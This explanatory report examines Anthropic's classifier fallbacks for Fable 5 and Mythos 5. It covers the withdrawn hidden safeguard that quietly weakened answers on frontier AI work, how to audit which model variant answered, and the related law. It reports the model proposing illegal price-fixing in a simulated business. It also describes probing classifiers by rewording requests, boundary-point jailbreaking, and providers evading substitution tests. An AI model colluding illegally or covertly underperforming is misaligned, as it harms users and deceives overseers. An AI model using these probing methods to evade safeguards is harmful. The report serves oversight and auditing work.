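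Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model they share. An investigator model tried to provoke bad behaviour in simulated situations, and a judge model scored the results. Anthropic ran about 2,900 of these investigations on the model without the new classifiers or fallback, covering misuse, misconduct by the model itself and ordinary work.

Anthropic tested the public system much less, running about 440 investigations of Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback switched on. These used only the misuse scenarios and one investigator model instead of two, with a limit of 50 actions. Fable 5 seemed less prone to misuse than Opus 4.8. More than half of the transcripts included a fallback.

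The smaller audit is useful evidence that the safeguards work against the misuse they target, but it could miss rarer faults. A fault that never appears in 440 independent investigations could still occur in up to about 0.7 percent of such investigations. With 2,900 investigations, that limit falls to about 0.1 percent. The smaller audit also left out the scenarios about ordinary work and the model's own misconduct, so it provides little evidence about an honest developer's agent that changes models halfway through a repair.

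The high fallback rate makes the audit's average hard to apply to normal use. If f is the share of conversations that fall back, the system's overall rate of bad behaviour is

(1 − f) × rate without fallback + f × rate with fallback

Suppose the rate is 1 percent for the main model and 0.2 percent for the fallback. In an audit where 55 percent of conversations fall back, the overall rate is 0.56 percent. In ordinary use, with 5 percent falling back, it is 0.96 percent. The audit makes the same system look much safer than it would be for most users. Evaluators should report both models' rates and the share of conversations that fell back.

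Some tests published under Fable 5's name involved no fallback. Andon Labs, an outside evaluator, had the model run a simulated vending-machine business, where it proposed illegal price-fixing to its competitors. No classifier fired, so the test measured only the underlying model, as Anthropic notes. The result is just as relevant to customers, because the safeguards presumably wouldn't have fired in a similar real business either. But the test isn't evidence about the whole system, including its switches.

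A system evaluation also goes out of date sooner than a model evaluation. The 440 investigations used the misuse classifiers from early June, and Anthropic changed some of them over the summer. Most of the 2,900 investigations would not need repeating after a classifier change, because the model's weights stay the same. Before each update reaches all its customers, the provider could rerun the 440 with the new classifiers and also test forced handoffs in ordinary coding sessions.

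## Hidden and disclosed switching

A provider that switches models has to decide whether to tell users when it happens. Anthropic at first decided not to tell users when one of Fable 5's safeguards took effect. The safeguard made the model less useful for building frontier AI models, and users would have seen only a weaker answer. Anthropic withdrew it within two days, after researchers objected to the secrecy and the restriction.

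### June 9 to 11, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. Page 13 described safeguards for requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as distributed training systems and machine-learning chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the main passage, in which Anthropic said it would make the model less effective on these requests through changes to the prompt, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA adapters. Fable 5 itself would still answer, and the user would not be notified.

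Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the answers to about 30 percent of their requests. Companies that train models probably send more than average, which would lower that share.

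The launch post did not mention this safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the post listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas the classifiers covered, and promised to tell users about every fallback.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects some of the reaction, which began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" supported the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected less to the secrecy than to the restriction, which he thought would slow research on diseases such as cancer.

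Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason. On Thursday, it revised the system card to match. The revised card mentions the hidden version only in its changelog and in a section on the model's welfare.

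### Anthropic's argument for secrecy

Anthropic explained its original choice in a short statement, which Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. People can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time to get right.
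3. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so it can target a narrower set of requests.
4. Hiding the safeguard therefore let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

The quickest way to make a visible classifier robust is to widen it so that it also catches rewordings, but a wider classifier catches more innocent requests too. This may be why Anthropic warned users that they might see more false alarms when it made the safeguard visible.

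### How much a notice helps an attacker

Good evidence supports the claim that people can probe visible safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a UK AI Security Institute method that gradually improves a prompt by checking whether the classifier flags each version. The method has found jailbreaks that work across many requests. A hidden safeguard gives the attacker a much less useful signal, because a poor answer may just be bad luck.

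Suppose Fable 5 normally writes working training code in 80 percent of attempts, but in 60 percent with the hidden safeguard on. By the formula used earlier for canary releases, an attacker needs about 80 answers to each of two wordings to tell whether only one of them triggers the safeguard. With a visible fallback, one answer to each is enough. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives the launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An attempt that uses 2,000 of each would cost 12 cents, so testing a new wording would cost about $10 with the hidden safeguard and at most 12 cents with the visible one.

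Ten dollars is still very little for a company that trains frontier models. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argued that a well-funded rival would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, so the secrecy would mainly fool ordinary users. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the full model do such work. That is fair, but a rival could compare many wordings of a request and keep whichever produced the best code. Hiding a safeguard probably slows such rivals down without stopping them.

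Another question in the post is why, if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, Anthropic didn't hide the ones for cyber and biology, where misuse could do more harm. Part of the answer may be that secrecy saved time, as Anthropic's statement suggests. If so, the hidden safeguard was a stopgap rather than a better design.

Anthropic later began to charge for some refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, which is further evidence that probing is a real drawback of visible switching. Companies don't usually charge customers for refused requests, so Anthropic presumably considered the problem serious.

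The charge for refused requests might deter a hobbyist, but a rich opponent, such as a rival laboratory, could easily pay it. At the launch price, a refused request of 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents, so a million of them cost $20,000.

### Speed and false alarms

Early experience supports Anthropic's claim that a visible safeguard built in a hurry flags too much. After the change, one user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Another was flagged for asking why few researchers had followed up a paper from 2012. On June 10, the biology classifier also downgraded the question "What is protein?" from a writer at Understanding AI, who got a normal answer to the same question soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

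These costs seem to have fallen. By September, frontier AI development was among the categories where Anthropic measured its lowest false-alarm rates, even though users could see every switch. Anthropic gives no figures, so the rate may still be too high, but the result suggests that a visible safeguard can become reasonably precise in about three months.

In June, Anthropic could have delayed the release, accepted more false alarms for a while, or hidden the safeguard. Lambert would have chosen delay, since he wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that a company shouldn't release a model if it can't meet its safety targets. But a delay would have kept the model from the great majority of users, whose requests had nothing to do with training frontier models. Accepting more false alarms was probably the least harmful choice, since a flagged user still got an answer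 from Opus 4.8 and knew where it came from.

### Errors nobody can appeal

A hidden safeguard can be narrow, but outsiders cannot verify that it is. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03 percent estimate, for example. Users can report a visible classifier that wrongly flags them, but if the classifier is hidden, they get a poor answer without knowing they were flagged. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, such reports had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise. The post also warns that a hidden safeguard could gradually cover more topics, and users would notice only that the model seemed worse.

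Even people whom the safeguard never affects may start to doubt their answers. Suppose 10 percent of Fable 5's answers are normally poor, and 50 percent are poor when the safeguard is on. A user who gets a poor answer can then work out how likely it is that the safeguard was on:

| User | Share of requests flagged | Chance that the safeguard was on, given a poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.03% | 0.15% |
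| Safety researcher whose work resembles frontier development | 5% | 21% |
| Engineer who builds large training systems | 30% | 68% |

Only the first flag rate is Anthropic's, and the others are assumptions. At these rates, an average user has almost no reason to worry, but a safety researcher might reasonably suspect one poor answer in five and can't find out which one.

The post's author asked many friends who work on AI safety, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. Anthropic's 0.03 percent figure counts weakened answers, so it leaves out people who avoided the model for fear of getting one.

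### Damage to evaluations and research

Independent tests of Fable 5 show how much evaluators depend on knowing about a switch. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, ran the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 percent with fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on, and 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Almost 38 points of the higher score came from Opus 4.8. Vals AI could publish both results because it knew which questions Fable 5 had refused.

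Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index. Identifying the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered in Agents' Last Exam required a search of separate log entries. The paper reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks, well above the 15 percent that a plain average of the paper's published pass rates implies.

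The hidden safeguard would have left no such record. It wasn't aimed at science questions, so it probably wouldn't have affected most benchmarks. The risk of misleading results was greatest for tests of how well a model can do AI research. These tests help outsiders judge how soon AI might speed up its own development, and a low score could mean either that the model lacked the ability or that Anthropic had suppressed it.

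Research results could also be wrong. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to write code for two training methods, and the safeguard weakens only the second piece of code. The first method then looks better, and the researcher may publish a false conclusion, whereas a refusal would only have delayed the work by an afternoon.

A provider's hidden safeguards also create a problem for the many safety researchers who study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The safeguards produce much the same behaviour, so a researcher who found it would not know whether the model or the company was responsible. In his first post on the release, Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned".

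Anthropic had written only that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness and that the model would still respond helpfully. Some critics called this "sabotage", which went beyond the evidence because the word suggests that the model would insert errors on purpose. But a user who found a bug in training code written by Fable 5 could not have told whether it was deliberate.

### The case for restricting this help

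There is a reasonable case for restricting help with frontier development. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, but they mainly restrain customers who intend to obey them. Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it was worried about speeding up developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but less well safeguarded, though it was unsure how severe this risk was.

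After the reversal, the company added a national-security argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them. The safeguards were meant to stop adversaries from using Claude to catch up, for instance by optimising their own chips.

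Critics disagreed about the restriction itself. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it. Lambert was sad about it but had expected something similar eventually, and he lost more trust over the secrecy than over the restriction. He proposed giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards once Anthropic had checked who they were.

Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he proposed that the company with the best model should let everyone except itself use it for frontier research. He thought the frontier would then stay where it was "by definition", but a rival could use Fable 5 to build something stronger, which would move the frontier. His other objection is more convincing. Anthropic kept the full model for its own research while limiting everyone else's, so the policy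 increased its lead whatever its motives.

The terms of service are also a poor guide to who deserves a hidden restriction. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* notes that the consumer version, read literally, covers the training of any machine-learning model, which would include much ordinary research. Someone who accepts misleading a company that is secretly copying Claude still needs a separate argument for misleading a student whom the classifier flagged by mistake.

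### Effects on the model

Anthropic also reported that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in running copies of Mythos 5. It compared this to the "answer thrashing" it had seen in an earlier model, which went back and forth between answers without settling on one.

The company then monitored later versions for signs of distress, both in the model's outputs and with probes of its internal activations, and found no increase in the launched version compared with the model without the safeguard. It also gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that replaced the hidden safeguard, though it had some concerns about that too.

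The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos*, suspects that the launched version did cause distress and that Anthropic's measurements missed it. He offers no competing measurement, but he notes that in other interviews the probes showed more joy and less fear when the interviewer claimed to be from Anthropic's welfare team, so the readings depend partly on what the model believes about the situation. Mythos 5 also repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value.

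It is uncertain whether a language model can suffer. The reasoning failures matter either way, because they show that Anthropic's first attempts to weaken one skill damaged the model's thinking more generally. This fits the earlier evidence that steering disturbs behaviour it isn't aimed at. Anthropic expected the launched version of the safeguard to have little effect beyond its target, but withdrew it before outsiders could test this.

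### Announcing a policy and announcing each switch

Anthropic publicly disclosed the hidden safeguard in the system card, but not the individual switches. In February, OpenAI's Codex had also rerouted customers without notifying them, but OpenAI apparently planned to add a notice, whereas Anthropic left it out on purpose.

Announcing the policy made public criticism possible, which worked within two days. If Anthropic had kept the policy secret as well, users would have had no reason to doubt their answers, but they would have been more thoroughly deceived, and a leak would probably have done more damage. The drawback of announcing only the policy is that everyone learns some answers may be deliberately weak without learning which ones.

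A notice for each switch lets the affected person reword the request, report a mistake or use another model. After the reversal, Lambert wrote that he could now try Fable 5 in his own work and see whether it restricted him. Anthropic has kept to this approach since. When it gave Opus 5.5 similar classifiers for frontier development, it told users they would see a notice after every fallback.

As a compromise between hiding and disclosing each switch, a provider could tell each organisation once a month how many weakened answers it had received. A researcher with a count of zero could stop worrying, and one with a count of 400 could complain. An attacker would learn much less than from an immediate notice, since a monthly total doesn't show which wording avoided the switch. But the researcher with 400 weakened answers still wouldn't know which results to throw away, so the provider would eventually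 have to identify those answers.

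## Recording and checking which variant answered

An output is auditable if an investigator can find out months later which variant produced it and what triggered the switch, and can rerun the request on the same variant. Suppose an agent at a clinic deletes a table of appointments in March, and in September the clinic's insurer asks whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 wrote the command. Either model could have written it, so the insurer can't tell from the conversation alone. An investigator can find out in minutes if the service kept a good serving record. Otherwise, outsiders can only test how the service behaves in September, and such tests rarely reveal a switch that fires on a few unusual requests.

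### What a serving record contains

Logging only the model name is not enough, because "claude-fable-5" referred to several configurations in the summer of 2026 alone. The name the user selected is even less reliable. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a ChatGPT user reported replies labeled "GPT‑5 used" while the model picker still showed GPT-4o. This is a single complaint, but a log that copied the picker's setting would record the wrong model for every such reply.

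A fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the checkpoint file | Did the provider replace the model but keep its name? |
| Adapter | "safety-2", with a hash of its file | Did a server load an old adapter with the same name? |
| Steering | Vector, layer, α = 0.5 | How hard did the vector push? |
| Prompt | System prompt, version 41 | Did the model have the latest instructions? |
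| Safeguards | Version of each classifier | Would a later classifier have flagged this request? |
| Trigger | "cyber", score 0.71, threshold 0.60 | Was the flag a close call? |
| Scope | Sticky, began with request 8c1f | Which earlier request caused the switch? |
| Software and sampling | Server version, temperature, seed | Can the provider reproduce the conditions? |

The hashes would reveal a server that still had the retired "safety-2" adapter, because they depend on a file's contents, not its name. Recording the threshold matters because the provider may have changed it since, and a score of 0.71 triggers a switch at 0.60 but not at 0.80.

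A timestamp can't replace these fields, because during a canary release 1 percent of accounts may have a different classifier from everyone else. The provider also needs to record requests that it didn't flag. If a dangerous request got through with a score of 0.58, the investigator will want to know that the threshold was 0.60.

Storage is a minor cost. At 500 bytes per record, a service handling a million requests an hour would generate about 2.2 terabytes of records in six months.

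Even a complete record rarely lets anyone reproduce the exact text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of the same two models, with the models set to always choose the most probable token. The outputs never matched exactly. Small differences in hardware and software slightly change the probabilities a model computes, which can change the token it chooses and, with it, the rest of the text.

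An investigator should therefore run the request many times on each variant. If one variant writes the deletion command in 30 of 100 runs and the other never does, that is good evidence that the first one wrote it in March. This works only if the provider has kept the old weights, adapters and prompts. If α changed during the session, the record must also show its value at each earlier turn, because cached text can carry the effects of the old setting into later turns.

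### Reading Anthropic's response

Each Claude API response includes part of a serving record. In the format Anthropic introduced in June 2026, the parts relevant to fallback are the `model` field, the `fallback` block that marks a handoff, and `usage.iterations`, the list of attempts. In that list, "message" marks a requested model that declined, and "fallback_message" marks the fallback model that served the turn.

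| What happened | `model` | `fallback` block | `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | Fable 5 | None | No "fallback_message" |
| Fable 5 declined and Opus 4.8 answered | Opus 4.8 | Present | "message" for Fable 5, "fallback_message" for Opus 4.8 |
| Sticky routing sent the turn straight to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | None | "fallback_message" for Opus 4.8 only |

Counting switched answers by searching for the fallback block misses turns like the one in the last row. No model declined that turn, so the content has no boundary to mark. Suppose the classifier flags call 20 of a 100-call agent session, and sticky routing keeps the rest of the session on Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 then answers 81 calls, but only one has a fallback block, so the search would find one switched answer and miss 80.

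*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, recommends checking `usage.iterations` instead and warns developers not to base statistics on the model they requested. A "fallback_message" entry shows only that a fallback model ran. It still appears if Opus 4.8 declines too, so the developer also has to check the stop reason to see whether the user got a refusal.

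When Fable 5 declines halfway through a streamed reply, the stream has already opened with Fable 5's name, so a program that logs the model at the start records the wrong one. Anthropic's pages give conflicting descriptions of what the developer sees when Fable 5 declines before writing anything. The Anthropic documentation describes a fallback block at the start of the stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues describe a retry with no visible fallback event. The usage list at the end of the stream is correct under either description.

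These fields still leave gaps. Anthropic has added the policy area to the June block, which originally named only the two models, but a developer can't see the classifier's version, score or threshold. For a turn under sticky routing, the developer has to search back through the conversation for the turn that caused the switch, because Anthropic keeps its own routing decision for only about an hour. The fallback helper in Anthropic's client library may leave even less of a record. After moving a conversation to Opus 4.8, it presumably sends later turns there as ordinary requests, so the developer's program should log the move.

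### How Inspect records a fallback

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, avoids the sticky-routing problem. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, each output records the requested model, the model that served it and the number of requests that fell back. Inspect also stores the chain of handoffs and Anthropic's list of attempts. A turn under sticky routing gets the same kind of entry but with an empty chain, so an evaluator can count it and distinguish it from a fresh refusal.

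Inspect then adds up the fallbacks for each test question, including those in subagents and in the models that grade the answers. If a grader switches models halfway through a benchmark, it may start to mark differently, which could look like a change in the model under test.

Three limitations remain. UK AISI writes that the API doesn't report why the first model declined once another model has answered. This conflicts with Anthropic's current documentation, perhaps because Inspect uses the June format. Without the refusal category, Inspect also underestimates costs, since Anthropic charges for early refusals in some categories and not in others. Finally, the sample script for finding fallbacks in old logs labels each one "refused this request", which would be wrong for a turn under sticky routing because the requested model never ran.

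When evaluators don't turn on fallback, a refusal usually scores zero, just like a failed attempt. Inspect has an option that stops the test question with an error instead, so refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of ability.

### Comparing samples from two endpoints

Outsiders seldom have records like these, so they have to infer the model from its answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that they typically see only the user-facing interface and do not control internal logging. Most research on inferring the model concerns companies that sell access to one model and secretly serve a cheaper one, but the same tests could in principle detect a safety switch.

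Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. For any two answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then computes

distance = (average match within the trusted sample) + (average match within the suspect sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

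If two answers from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, but two answers from different samples match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical models it should be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and checks how often the distance between them is at least 6.

The test detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights, 77.4 percent of the time, using about 10 answers per prompt and up to 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

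The test weakens quickly when only some answers come from another model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed version of it. When the compressed version supplied 20 percent of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, the same as its false alarm rate for an honest service. A compressed copy is an unusually close substitute, so a switch to a different model should be easier to detect. But a pass is still weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on unofficial resellers, cautions that the test covers only the samples evaluated and can't certify that a service is faithful.

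Asking a model for its name is a poor way to check which variant answered. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models gave at best their family and developer, and a one-line system prompt could make several of them answer that they were Llama.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely next tokens. These carry far more information than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to a service every hour, requested one token of output, and compared one day's average log probabilities with the next day's. Averaging is necessary because the numbers fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed.

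In laboratory tests, this test detected a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier cases. Two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply, so the causes remain unknown.

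Adapters were the hardest change to detect, both for this method and for competing methods. After the same number of training steps, a LoRA adapter changed the weights of a small Qwen model 250 to 3,000 times less than full training did. A safety adapter trained on thousands of documents would change the weights more than these adapters did, so it should be easier to detect, as long as it is on during the audit.

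The method also requires the provider to return log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, did so, and in March 2025 Anthropic's API offered none. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by using prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. A small change to the model breaks the tie, which the auditor can see from the text alone. Finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs.

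### Newer tests for partial switching

Several tests from 2026 are designed to detect services that send only a fraction of requests to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses requests for random digits or coin flips, because each model's "random" answers follow their own pattern. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the real model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and that other models answer differently.

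*API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary prompts and measures how surprising each answer is to the advertised model:

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If the expected surprise is 40, the standard deviation 5 and the actual surprise 58, z is 3.6. The test first fits one temperature setting to the whole batch, so that providers aren't penalized for a harmless choice of settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the test can't be used on closed models such as Fable 5.

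| Test | What the auditor sends | Reported result for partial switching |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, as run by Cai and colleagues | Short passages to continue | No better than chance at 20% switched |
| Zhang and colleagues | Requests for random numbers | 85% detection at 30% switched |
| Fang and colleagues | Obscure factual questions | 95% detection at 15–55% switched, depending on the models |
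| *API-TAIL* | 200 ordinary prompts | 33–100% detection at 10% switched, for the main substitutes |

The figures come from different models and aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues' result covers only pairs of models that a pilot test could tell apart. The result for *API-TAIL* also depends on the settings. When an older Qwen model from its developer's own platform supplied 10 percent of the answers, 400 requests with fixed settings and short answers detected it 71 percent of the time, but the detection rate was zero with default settings and longer answers.

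The researchers also tend to get worse results from rival methods than the original papers reported. Zhang and colleagues reported false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases, but when Fang and colleagues ran the same test, it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints. An independent comparison would be valuable, because a false alarm means accusing an honest provider of fraud.

### Why rare switches escape these tests

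All of these results assume that the service switches a random share of requests, but a safety switch depends on the topic. Random digits, obscure facts and the letter "x" don't resemble cyberattacks or virology, so they wouldn't trigger the classifier however many times the auditor asked. The service would pass every test even if it switched variants for every question about viruses. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that when routing depends on content, their estimate may not represent the service's overall traffic.

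Ordinary prompts help only a little. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard of June 2026 to affect 0.03 percent of traffic. If an auditor sends 200 prompts that resemble average traffic, the chance that even one triggers such a switch is

1 − 0.9997^200 ≈ 6 percent

A test that works with 200 requests at a 10 percent switching rate would need at least 67,000 at 0.03 percent to collect the same 20 switched answers. Those answers would also be mixed in with far more normal ones, some of which look odd by chance. If that noise is the limiting factor, the number of requests needed grows with the square of the drop in switching rate, to about 22 million.

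An auditor can try to trigger the switch by asking about the restricted topic. If 200 questions on training large models triggered it a third of the time, as they might, the newer tests could easily detect it. But the auditor has to guess the topic, and questions about malware or pathogens can get an account restricted. Some switches also apply only to particular accounts, so a test from a new account would miss them. OpenAI, for example, rerouted certain Codex customers after their accounts were repeatedly flagged.

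The auditor also needs a baseline for the comparison. If the suspected switch is a fallback to Opus 4.8, the auditor can ask Opus 4.8 the same questions directly and see whether the answers match. If the provider has instead attached an adapter or steering vector to Fable 5, the auditor has no public version of the unrestricted model to query on that topic. The auditor could compare answers to matched pairs of questions, one inside the restricted area and one just outside it, but a weaker answer to the restricted question might only mean that it was harder.

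A dishonest provider can also recognise the tests. Cai and colleagues describe a service that sends known benchmark questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. They consider trusted hardware the most robust defence. It runs the model in a sealed area of the chip and issues a signed statement of the code and weights it loaded. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by less than 3 percent and increased the time to the first token by about 16 percent. For a service that switches variants, the statement would also have to cover the adapter, the system prompt and the router. Otherwise it would prove only that the right base weights were present.

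### What the law requires

Outside tests are weak, so checking which variant answered depends largely on whether the law makes providers keep records. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, but they don't apply yet. The Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, that postponed these duties. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

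Article 12 sets a minimum list of log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. The list includes the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but not the model version. For other high-risk systems, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use.

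Whether this covers a switch for a single request is open to interpretation. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants with Fable 5, and the biology classifier sends virologists' CVs to Opus 5. Two applicants for the same job could then get their scores from different models. An investigator who suspects unfair treatment would need to know that, so there is a strong case that the log must show it. The rule on substantial modifications helps less, because the EU AI Act counts only changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. A provider that described its fallback rules in that assessment could switch models daily without making a substantial modification.

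The duty to keep logs also has a gap. *Article 19*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. The company that sells the hiring tool controls the API responses, which show that Opus 5 answered, but not Anthropic's classifier scores. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* says the employer that uses the tool has a similar six-month duty for the logs it controls. Six months is also short for an investigation that starts late. In the clinic example, the insurer would ask in September, just as the March records could lawfully be deleted.

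Technical standards may fill in the details. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a draft European standard and a related international one that call for logs linked to a system's design decisions and data flows. A record of variants would fit well in such logs, but neither standard was final when Smith (2026) reviewed them in June in *Two standards, one architecture*. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says that logs typically already include model versions, but argues that this isn't enough because many failures come from unclear roles and poor human oversight, which a log of system events doesn't capture.

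In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report. Neither law requires developers to log which variant produced each answer, but a company would find it hard to explain an incident that quickly without knowing which variant was running.

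### Privacy and security costs

The fields of a serving record that identify the variant contain nothing private, but the field that records what triggered the switch can. A record that a self-harm classifier fired on a named person's message reveals something about their health, even without the message text. Flags for cyber or biology could make an innocent researcher look like a suspect. Providers should restrict access to the trigger field more tightly than to the rest, and EU data protection law may limit how long they can keep it.

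Running a request again requires the whole conversation, which is much more sensitive than a record of which variant answered. A provider could leave the text with the customer and store only a hash of it with the record. In a dispute, the customer supplies the conversation and the provider checks it against the hash. An ordinary hash does not fully protect short messages, because someone who steals the log can hash likely sentences and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The arrangement fails if the customer has deleted the conversation or has a reason to hide it, so a provider may still want to keep the text of a few serious cases under stricter rules.

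Disclosing more detail also helps attackers. If customers could see that a request scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.60, they could reword it and watch the score fall, which would help them far more than a notice that a switch took place. The provider can tell customers which variant answered and which policy area was involved, and share scores and thresholds only with its own staff and with auditors bound to secrecy.

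Log probabilities involve a similar conflict. They make outside monitoring cheap and sensitive, but Chauvin and colleagues note that others have used them to recover hidden prompts and infer parts of a model's internal structure. According to Cai and colleagues, several large providers removed or restricted an API feature for adjusting token scores after researchers showed that it could expose a model's full output probabilities. A provider may have good security reasons to withhold log probabilities, but its customers then depend more on the provider's own records.
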